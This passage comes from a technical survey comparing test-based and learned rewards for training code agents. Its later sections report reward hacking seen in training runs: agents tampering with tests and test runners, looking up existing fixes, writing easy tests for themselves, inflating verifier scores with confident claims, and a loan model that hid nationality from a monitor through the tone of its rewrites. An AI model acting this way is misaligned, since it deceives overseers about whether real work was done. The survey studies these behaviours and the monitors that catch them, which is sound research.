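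Another possible cause is how they chose pairs. They left out programs that passed no tests, because small syntax errors or missing packages had caused many of those failures. The reward model therefore had no examples of code that fails every test, which a base model probably writes more often than an instruction-trained one. A test suite gives such code a score of zero without any training examples.

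The same reward model was more useful for choosing among finished programs than for training. Using it to pick the best of 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct raised the average score from 55.2 to 57.8, while training with it raised the average only to 55.3. This fits the theory that a policy can learn during training to write programs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. But the runs may also have been too short to help much, since training with the test reward raised the average only to 55.9.

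Each run made one pass over the hardest quarter of the questions and finished within six hours on eight H100 chips. The run from the base model took 80 steps, while DeepSeek-AI used thousands for R1. These runs were too short to show whether either reward stops helping after 500 steps.

### A reward model that beat tests

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. They used newer base models and three reward models: Skywork's general-purpose model, AceCoder's model, and their own, CodeScaler. The scores below are average percentages of correct programs on four benchmarks.

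| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCoder reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

AceCoder's reward model again did worse than tests, by 3.8 points on the smaller policy and about 1 point on the larger. CodeScaler outperformed tests by 1.6 and 4.2 points. It also outperformed them on two large collections of synthetic problems, by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

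CodeScaler was trained on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote while training on test results, including both early attempts and later, better ones. A program counted as good only if it passed every test. During reinforcement learning, a program that didn't parse got a reward of zero. Any other program got ln(1 + e^z), where z is the reward model's raw score. This is always positive, so programs that parsed always scored higher than those that didn't.

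Several of these choices mattered. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also counted programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as good, the 8-billion-parameter policy's average fell from 38.56 to 37.94. Adding the syntax check and the new scoring rule to Skywork's reward model raised its LiveCodeBench score from 18.5 to 20.7, still below the 23.6 achieved with tests. CodeScaler's size also mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter version reached only 35.40, below the test reward, while the 4-billion-parameter version roughly matched the test reward at 37.20.

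The quality of the original tests affected the learned reward. When the reward model learned from synthetic tests instead of verified ones, the resulting policy scored 4.4 points lower on Codeforces problems and 2.6 lower on CodeContests. CodeScaler first needed a test-based training run on the same 24,000 problems, so its win doesn't show that developers can do without good tests.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the win to the finer differences that a learned score can express. Given one right and one wrong program, CodeScaler scored the wrong one higher about 12% of the time. The policy apparently didn't learn to exploit these errors enough to cancel the benefit, at least during the experiment.

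A reward model can also grade problems that have no tests. The researchers added 20,000 such problems, and the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 39.60 with CodeScaler, about a point more than before. The older reward models did badly on the larger set. With Skywork's, responses grew very long and training collapsed. With AceCoder's, performance declined throughout training and the policy scored 32.43, slightly less than on the smaller set. The new problems had no tests, so there was no test-based run to compare with.

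Other than DeepSeek-AI's, these policies had at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks also used tests to decide whether programs were correct, so the readability of the code did not affect the scores. The results therefore show which reward is better for training a model to pass new tests, which is the task most favourable to a test-based reward.

### Learning to write the tests

A middle way is to have a model write the tests and then run the policy's code against them. The policy can't earn reward just by writing code that looks right, but it can still earn reward for incorrect code if the tests miss the errors.

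Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and CURE runs every program against every generated test and a set of trusted tests. A program earns one point for each trusted test it passes. A generated test that accepts every program that passed all the trusted tests earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. Any other generated test loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

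Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are right. A test that accepts all 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones gets a reward of 7. A test that rejects a right program and accepts 3 wrong ones gets −3. A test that every program passes gets 0, whereas a simpler reward for accepting right programs would have encouraged such tests. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time with the simpler reward and 36.5% of the time with CURE's.

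Training two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, for 350 steps on 4,500 contest problems raised the accuracy of their tests by an average of 37.8 points and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3 points. When the models used their own tests to choose among 16 programs, the gain in program accuracy was 9.0 points. But the programs were rewarded using trusted tests during training, so these gains don't show that generated tests can replace trusted ones. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment, using a trained 4-billion-parameter test writer as the only source of reward for a 14-billion-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the policy had improved about as much as one trained on trusted tests.

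*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a test-writing model against bugs that become harder to find. The model receives a problem and a faulty program, and writes a test consisting of an input and its expected output. It earns a reward if a reference solution gives the same output, and a larger one if the faulty program also fails the test. Once the model can expose a faulty program, GPT-4o-mini writes more solutions to the problem until one passes the model's test but fails the human-written tests. That program becomes the next target. Li and colleagues used ordinary attempts at the problem because asking for deliberately subtle bugs produced a worse test writer.

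The 7-billion-parameter version wrote a correct test that exposed the bug in 36.99% of cases, compared with 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier test writer trained on fixed examples. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning, since a version without the escalating bugs still reached 34.02%. The full method exposed only 21% of the hardest third of the bugs.

Li and colleagues compared generated and human-written tests for choosing among several programs. The chosen program was correct 35.00% of the time with ATGen's tests, 30.67% with UTGen's, and 38.33% with human-written tests. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with generated tests as its reward, and ATGen's tests produced a better policy than UTGen's or those of an untrained model. They conclude that such tests can replace human-written ones, but this training comparison didn't include a policy trained on human-written tests.

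Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, instead prepare better tests before training begins. A language model first writes many solutions to a problem. From those that pass some existing tests and fail others, the researchers keep one program for each pattern of failures. They then give the model these faulty programs and have it write tests to break them. A checking program removes inputs that violate the problem's rules, a reference solution supplies the expected outputs, and the researchers keep only tests that expose at least one faulty program. They group tests that catch the same programs and select from each group so that the suite covers many kinds of mistakes.

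Qwen3-32B scored 68.39 on LiveCodeBench after training on about 3,300 problems with roughly 40 new tests each. It scored 65.41 with the original tests and 66.21 with the best competing method. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method also changed the reward. A program got 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passed. The competing methods used plain pass or fail. With that simpler reward, the model scored 67.84 with the new tests, so better tests account for about 2.4 of the 3 points gained over the original tests.

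The partial reward helped most when the tests were least reliable. It added 0.6 points with the finished suite and 1.2 when the researchers skipped the check for invalid inputs. Even with that check, about 10% of the accepted tests were invalid, and under a pass/fail reward a correct program can lose its entire reward because of one bad test. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also proposes rewarding partial success on tests, to get a denser signal without the misalignment and added computation of a reward model.

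All of these methods still need trusted tests or solutions. CURE uses trusted tests to decide which programs are right, while ATGen and the method of Zhang and colleagues need reference solutions, which contest problems often have but open-ended requests do not.

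## Training experiments on repository-level bug fixing

Fixing a bug in a real repository can take an agent a hundred steps, many of them spent searching and reading code. Most of the experiments on this kind of task measure success on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories. An agent resolves an issue if its fix passes the tests.

### How SWE-RM learned to grade rollouts

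SWE-RM is a reward model that scores a rollout by the probability it assigns to YES. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. To train it, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 rollouts in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder attempted issues from four public collections. They labelled the roughly 100,000 usable rollouts by test results.

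To make the labels more reliable, they dropped issues that no rollout had solved, because their tests were often too strict or their descriptions too vague. This removed some false negatives but no false positives.

The whole transcript also has to fit in the reward model's input. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which was common for earlier reward models, the model could score only 12.5% of rollouts. With 256,000 tokens it could score all of them, and the share of issues resolved by the attempt it selected from 32 rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

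### Four rewards for the same policy

Shum and colleagues then used the reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy started from the same base model as SWE-RM, after some training on agent transcripts. It made 16 attempts at each issue, and the algorithm computed advantages as GRPO does. There was no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

They compared four rewards: test results alone, SWE-RM's score alone, a hybrid of the two, and the score of a worse reward model. With s as SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward was

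$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the fix passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A passing rollout always earns at least as much as a failing one. Unlike a gate, this formula also ranks the failures.

Training can still reinforce a failed attempt even when every pass earns a higher reward than every failure. Suppose a group has four attempts: one passes with a score of 0.6, one fails with 0.9, one fails with 0.2 and one doesn't finish and scores 0.3. Their rewards are 1.6, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.2, and their advantages are about +1.42, +0.40, −0.62 and −1.20. Training therefore makes the failure that scored 0.9 more likely, whereas with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 otherwise, its advantage would have been −0.58. Reinforcing this attempt is useful if the tests wrongly rejected a good fix or if the attempt was nearly right, and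 harmful if SWE-RM scored a bad fix too highly.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, add a small bonus to the test reward without training a separate reward model. The policy compares pairs of its own rollouts that had the same test result, and its preferences determine the bonus, which is bounded so that a failing rollout never scores above a passing one. They report consistent gains for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

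In Shum and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with the hybrid reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM's score alone brought faster early progress but a weaker final result, which they attributed to errors in the unverified score. Training on tests alone started slowly and levelled off early, probably because the signal was sparse and some tests were faulty.

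A three-point difference on 500 issues is 15 issues, and the sampling error on each score is about two points. The same four policies were also tested on four other benchmarks, which include newer issues, other programming languages and command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each policy completed.

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
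|---|---|---|---|---|
| hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid reward beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on every benchmark, so its advantage probably isn't due to the particular issues in SWE-bench Verified. It could still be due to chance variation between training runs, since the same trained policies produced all these scores. SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, except on Terminal Bench, where it scored 1.3 points higher.

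Training with the worse reward model hurt performance by far more than the gap between training with tests and training with SWE-RM, even though the worse model had looked comparable to SWE-RM at picking the best attempt.

### Equal at selection, different in training

Shum and colleagues had seen this problem earlier with two small reward models, which they call verifiers A and B. When they used the verifiers to pick the best of several attempts, A raised the share of resolved issues by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When they trained a policy with each, the one trained with A improved smoothly, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

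Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every score in the group. Suppose an agent makes two right and two wrong attempts at an issue. One reward model scores the right ones 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.3 and 0.1. Another scores the right ones 0.9 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.6. Both give the highest score to the same right attempt. But in training, the second model's scores give the other right attempt an advantage of −1.59, the largest in magnitude in the group, and give one of the wrong attempts +0.65.

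AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this kind of error. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right rollout τ⁺ scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one τ⁻:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(\tau^{+}) > s(\tau^{-})\big)$$

A tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. In the example, the first model has an AUC of 1. The second has an AUC of 0.5 because it orders only two of the four pairs correctly. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than Verifier B's.

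Calibration is about the size of the scores. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the rollouts it scores at 0.7 are right. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), Shum and colleagues sorted n rollouts into ten bins by score and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of rollouts in bin m, acc is the fraction of them that are right, and conf is their average score. For example, suppose a model gives half of its rollouts a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.2. If 60% of the first half and 20% of the second half are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Verifier B's error was about three times A's.

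Models A and B each learned from about 20,000 rollouts. A's data had a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures and came from several policies and collections, while B's had a 1:4 ratio and came only from Claude attempting issues in one collection. A separate comparison suggests that how well a model selects among attempts is a poor guide to its calibration. When Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8, the share of issues resolved by picking from 32 attempts stayed between 60.2% and 62.0%, while the calibration error ranged from 0.080 to 0.349.

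### Does a reward have to be calibrated?

Shum and colleagues argue that miscalibrated scores bias training. They derive that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true label. But the derivation also needs to assume that, among rollouts with equal scores, correctness is unrelated to the behaviour that the update changes.

A reward model can have perfect calibration and a high AUC but still provide no training signal. Suppose half the issues are easy, with 90% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A reward model that scores every attempt at an easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1 has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.90 over all the rollouts. But all attempts at the same issue get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

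This model gets a high AUC because AUC also compares attempts at different issues, and Shum and colleagues calculated it over all 16,000 rollouts in their evaluation together. In best-of-n selection, the model's pick would be no better than a random one. SWE-RM does better than random, and its picks from 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

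Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, take a different view of calibration from Shum and colleagues. They show that adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the group's average removes it. Scores therefore don't have to be calibrated across tasks, as long as they preserve the differences between attempts at the same task. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also removes any common scale factor. Calibration matters more in a hybrid reward, where the learned score is combined with a fixed reward for passing the tests and their relative sizes matter.

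The evidence that calibration matters independently of AUC is weaker than the evidence that selection performance is a poor guide to training. Verifier B was worse than A on both AUC and calibration. The poorly calibrated model in the four-way comparison also had a lower AUC, and it had learned from only about 5,000 rollouts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. Rescaling B's scores to match the observed success rates, while keeping their order, would help separate the two explanations because it would correct the calibration without changing the AUC.

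Measurements of a reward model's quality can also become outdated as the policy changes. Masud and colleagues list calibration drift among the challenges for reward design, and call for checks against execution or later performance. SWE-RM's calibration error was about 0.05 on rollouts from the two Qwen3-Coder models and 0.08 on those from OpenHands-LM-32B. When Yao and colleagues later used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts by newer policies, its choices resolved 61.6% of issues with Nemotron 3 Ultra and 67.6% with Qwen 3.6 27B, about three points more than a random choice in each case. The policy also changes during a long training run, although usually less abruptly than in a switch between models.

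### What generated tests and reward models miss

Combining tests with learned scores would add little if both made the same mistakes. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined where each goes wrong, using 26 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent at each SWE-bench Verified issue. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of issues, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4%.

The test-based verifier didn't have access to the benchmark's tests. A second agent explored each repository and wrote scripts of ten tests for the issue, and the verifier also ran the repository's existing tests to exclude fixes that broke something else. The learned verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model that answered YES or NO, much like SWE-RM. The test-based verifier chose a correct fix for 43.7% of issues, and the learned verifier did so for 42.8%. Neither improved much beyond that with more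 attempts.

The generated tests often failed to separate correct fixes from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect fixes. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct fix, often because of errors in the tests. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect fixes and rejected correct ones.

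The learned verifier could distinguish between fixes that passed the same number of tests, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its work. When Jain and colleagues retrained it on the final code change alone, it chose a correct fix for only 37.6% of issues. In one case, the verifier accepted a wrong fix to the mathematics library SymPy, and its attention was strongest on passages where the agent claimed that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked.

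Such claims are useful evidence until the score becomes a training reward. The agent can then earn that reward more easily by writing a confident summary than by fixing the bug. SWE-RM has the same risk, although Shum and colleagues' hybrid reward limits how much the agent can gain from a false claim.

Jain and colleagues combined the verifiers by shortlisting the fixes with the highest learned scores, ranking those by how many generated tests they passed, and breaking ties with the learned score. This resolved 51.0% of issues and closed about 55% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among the fixes, compared with about 30% for each verifier alone. Without the shortlist, the combination resolved 49.8%, probably because the shortlist removes some wrong fixes that would have ranked highly because of misleading tests. With only the repository's existing tests, it resolved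 47.4%.

These results help explain why a hybrid reward could outperform either of its parts, but they come from selection, so they don't show that the combination would hold up during training.

### Rewarding good steps

Rewarding an agent for passing the tests at the end of a rollout also rewards every wasted step along the way. An agent may try to open files that don't exist or repeat the same search ten times and still fix the bug. Another may reproduce the bug and find its cause, but fail because of a small final mistake.

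In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge with a rubric to select a coding agent's steps. At each step, the agent proposed three or five actions, and the judge chose one after scoring each on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, using information it already had, and avoiding errors. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven steps. Huang and colleagues kept only rollouts that passed the tests and trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate 500 of them. They trained the baseline to imitate 500 rollouts selected by tests alone.

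| How the training rollouts were chosen | Issues resolved | Rollouts that ran tests | Rollouts with avoidable errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 28.0% | 76.6% | – | – |
| tests only | 36.6% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| tests, judge choosing among 3 actions | 39.3% | 86.9% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| tests, judge choosing among 5 actions | 42.6% | 87.8% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| tests, judge choosing 7-step segments | 40.2% | 89.6% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
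| tests, judge choosing 5-step segments | 40.5% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The judge's choices produced better models in every version, and the models made fewer careless errors. But the judge had the correct fix in its prompt, so the judge could steer the agent towards the right file. Some of the gain may come from this information rather than from the rubric.

The judge also resolved more issues than the original policy when used as an agent, 43% against 28%. To check whether this difference in ability explained the gain, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger policy that already resolved 48.0%. Imitating rollouts chosen by tests alone lowered this to 46.8%, which they regard as normal fluctuation, while adding the judge raised it to 50.6%. A judge weaker than the policy can apparently still recognize useful steps, at least when given the answer. However, if a 1.2-point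 fall is normal fluctuation, a 2.6-point rise isn't much stronger evidence of a real effect.

This method also avoids the hardest problem with learned rewards, which is that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes over repeated attempts. Here the policy generates only one set of rollouts and then imitates the chosen ones. Huang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with their rubric to future work.

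### Scoring rollouts before they finish

Yao and colleagues used a rubric for reinforcement learning, and stopped each rollout after 40 steps instead of waiting for the final test result. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), starts with finished rollouts whose test results are known. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compares the successes with the failures on each task and writes criteria specific to that task, such as whether the agent found the relevant code or checked for new faults after an edit. A search then adjusts the weights of the criteria so that the rubric's scores agree better with the test results.

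During training, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores each unfinished rollout h on every criterion k:

$$s(h) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k(h)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here r_k is the score on a criterion and w_k is its weight. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Yao and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, and they discard groups whose scores are too similar. Both choices prevent a tiny difference between scores from producing a full-sized update.

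The experiments trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 policy on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 200 others, across three different splits. One baseline, TMax, ran every rollout to the end and used the fraction of tests passed as its reward. A second baseline also used the final test result but updated the policy only on the first 40 steps.

The starting policy resolved 44.5% of test issues. TMax raised this to 49.7%, the second baseline to 49.8% and CER to 51.6%. The second baseline's result shows that training on only the first 40 steps doesn't explain CER's lead. The 95% intervals are about one point either way, but they cover only variation in the evaluation attempts, not in the training runs.

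CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, including those used by the judge. Its rollouts averaged 37.3 turns, compared with 60.2 for TMax. TMax had to discard 34.3% of its groups, compared with 9.9% for CER, because every attempt in a group earned the same reward. Theory predicts this sparse-reward problem. The token count excludes what was needed to build the rubrics, namely finished rollouts and work by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the saving depends on how often developers reuse the rubrics.

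Among pairs of attempts with different test results, CER scored the successful attempt higher only 60.9% of the time. This doesn't rule out training on the score, because even perfect estimates of each attempt's chance of success would often disagree with the final result. If one unfinished attempt has a 60% chance of success and another has a 40% chance, and exactly one succeeds, it will be the better one only about 69% of the time. The final result also depends on luck in the steps after the first 40, so the score can be a better guide to those first 40 steps.

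Rubric quality still mattered. In preliminary experiments, training on rubrics that a weaker model wrote without the test results worked less well than training on tests. CER's small lead thus depends on rubrics written by a strong model that is given the test results of earlier attempts, so it still requires tasks with tests.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a more cautious method. A reward model estimates the chance of success after each step, and training stops a rollout early only when the estimate is very high or very low. The predicted outcome then becomes the reward. Other rollouts run to the end and earn their real reward. The developers can also force some rollouts in each group to finish, which provides fresh results to learn from.

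Tests can also give earlier feedback without any learned reward. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, run the task's tests in a copy of the repository after every edit. For a bug fix, the state of the code after step t gets the value

$$\Phi_t = p_t - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[b_t > 0] - 0.5\, b_t$$

where p_t is the fraction of the originally failing tests that now pass, and b_t is the fraction of the originally passing tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if anything has broken. Suppose an edit fixes two of four failing tests but breaks four of 200 others. The value rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39, and repairing the damage later adds 0.11.

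At each step, the agent receives a scaled share of the change in value, in addition to the final test reward, so it can't gain reward by breaking code and then repairing it. Running the tests alongside the agent added only about two seconds of waiting on average. Cui and colleagues report substantial gains on bug fixing and on writing whole repositories. The sparse signal from tests is one of the main arguments for learned rewards. Their method addresses that problem, but it can't reward anything the tests don't check.

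### Dependence on tests and the length of training

All of these learned rewards, or the training around them, depend on tests. Even *SWE-World* (2026), which replaces test execution during training with a learned reward model, measures that model's accuracy against real test results.

The final scores also came from tests, which limits the comparison. SWE-bench Verified's tests reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones. If SWE-RM gave high scores to correct fixes that the tests reject, training with it might produce more of them, but the benchmark would count them as failures. Any wrong fixes it rewarded would count as successes if they passed the tests. The benchmark is also a narrow sample, with 231 of its 500 issues from the web framework Django.

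The methods mostly differ by two to six points, and the experiments provide little evidence of how much results would vary across repeated training runs. The three splits used by Yao and colleagues provide the most evidence, but two of them include Django in both the training and test data.

It is less clear how the rewards compare under much longer training. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with test-based rewards reached its best validation score after 128 to 256 steps, while the score with CER was still rising slightly between steps 384 and 512. That favours the learned reward, but each split had only 250 training tasks, and TMax was designed for 14,600. The policy trained with test-based rewards may have stopped improving because too few tasks were still useful for training, rather than because of a limit in the reward itself.

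In Shum and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first, then fell behind the one trained with the hybrid reward. It may have been nearing the point of overoptimization, where further training against the learned reward makes the policy worse. But the same slowdown would occur if SWE-RM didn't reliably score correct patches above incorrect ones on the remaining issues. Separating these explanations requires training well past the slowdown to see whether the learned score keeps rising while results on held-out tests fall.

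## How models exploit test rewards during training

Models can hack rewards based on running code, just as they can hack neural reward models, which DeepSeek-AI avoided for R1-Zero partly for this reason. In several documented training runs, models learned to pass tests or speed checks without doing the work. In some of these runs, legitimate results got worse while the measured reward stayed high or kept rising.

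### A pass rate that hid a decline

A test suite checks only the final state of a repository, not how the agent reached it. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed the full rollouts of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, on its own training tasks. The team had already removed later commits, which could contain the fix, from the repositories' histories and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It still found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Of all rollouts, 60.0% passed the tests.

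| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| shaping the fix to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
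| looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The first five behaviours exploit something already in the environment, and rollouts that included them passed less often than average. The Qwen Team concludes that its precautions had made these shortcuts less effective. That is plausible, but agents may also tamper with tests mostly on tasks they can't solve, so the shortcuts may still have helped them pass more often on those tasks. Rollouts that included the last two behaviours, in which the agent searches for the answer, passed more often than average.

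Held-out tests wouldn't catch a published fix that the agent found and reused, because the code is usually correct. But rewarding these solutions trains the agent to get better at searching, which doesn't help a project owner who wants an export feature that nobody has written yet.

When the team kept training without any check on behaviour, the pass rate could rise while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. Late in the run, the rate of legitimate solutions fell sharply. This is overoptimization of a reward that came entirely from running tests.

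### Penalizing shortcuts

The Qwen Team's remedy was a monitor that checks the log of each rollout, including its commands, network accesses, opened files and final code. It compares the log with a list of risky patterns, such as opening a page that shows the merged fix. For each pattern, the list specifies what evidence to look for, what information might leak and how to respond. If a rollout matches a pattern, the team reduces its reward.

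The list grows during training. After each interval, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, favouring those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. A reviewing agent checks them for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list before the next round.

The team then tested models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. Passes that set off the monitor are counted as "shortcut" and the rest as "clean", so the two rates add up to the ordinary pass rate. Each cell gives the figure without the monitor first, then the figure with it.

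| Benchmark | Clean passes | Shortcut passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

With the monitor, shortcut passes fell on average from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a developer looking only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

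The 20-point rise in clean passes came mainly from the model trying to solve nearly every issue legitimately, rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. Without the monitor, about 62% of attempts were clean, and roughly 65% of those passed. With it, almost 99% were clean, and about 61% of those passed. The two groups of clean attempts may differ in difficulty, since an agent might take shortcuts more often on hard issues.

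All of these figures depend on the monitor's accuracy. It may flag an agent that opened a suspicious page but would have fixed the bug anyway, which makes the unmonitored model look worse than it is. It may also miss shortcuts that aren't on its list. Missed shortcuts are the more worrying error for the monitored model, because training penalized only the shortcuts that the monitor detected. Having a language model review a sample of unflagged passes reduces this risk, but that model can also miss shortcuts.

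Test rewards with such a monitor therefore depend partly on learned judgement. They still have an advantage over a learned reward, because the monitor can only reduce the reward. An agent that fools the monitor gets only the reward the tests alone would have given, so it can't get a high score for code that fails every test, as it could by fooling a reward model.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models recognize reward hacks. Of its 517 rollouts, 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of hack. On a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged rollouts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models had more trouble with hacks they could recognize only by understanding the task than with hacks visible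 in the code's form.

These results may understate what a monitor can do in training, because a coding agent wrote the rollouts under instructions to make the hacks subtle. Newer models may also do better, and a monitor can be given a list of known hacking patterns. Deshpande and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Still, the gain from comparison suggests showing the monitor several attempts together, which is practical because GRPO already produces a group of attempts at every task.

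### When the model writes its own tests

A model that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash and short Python problems. The model wrote ten tests for a problem, and a language model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a program and earned reward according to how many of its tests the program passed.

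Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too simple, followed by programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on held-out tests. The researchers compared this with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which uses the same two scores but changes what each step learns from. At step t, ordinary training favours actions that increase

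$$r_t + \sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

where r_t is the immediate reward, the sum covers later rewards, and γ sets how much these count. MONA drops the sum and favours actions that increase

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In this experiment, the score for the tests served as the approval.

For illustration, suppose a model writes tests and then a program. Easy and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, but the program would pass 90% of the easy tests and only 50% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training gives the test-writing step a total reward of 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model becomes more likely to write easy tests. MONA gives that step a reward of 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

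Over ten training runs with each method, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward than models trained ordinarily, but their programs did better on held-out tests. Models in both groups tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer didn't have to recognize easy tests as a problem.

The setting was artificial. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that the instruction probably affected how it learned. The setting also had only two steps, compared with a hundred or more in many repository tasks.

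A model trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term plan unless the overseer can see the plan's value in advance. In a small simulated world where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, letting the agent plan further ahead generally improved its performance but also made this exploit more likely. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that returns the expected output for each known test. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would increase monitoring first.

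Another of their experiments suggests that a model may not be behaving as intended even when a monitor finds almost nothing to penalize. A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the penalties fell almost to zero, but the model's decisions were better than they could have been without knowing the nationality. Its rewrites conveyed nationality through their tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others.

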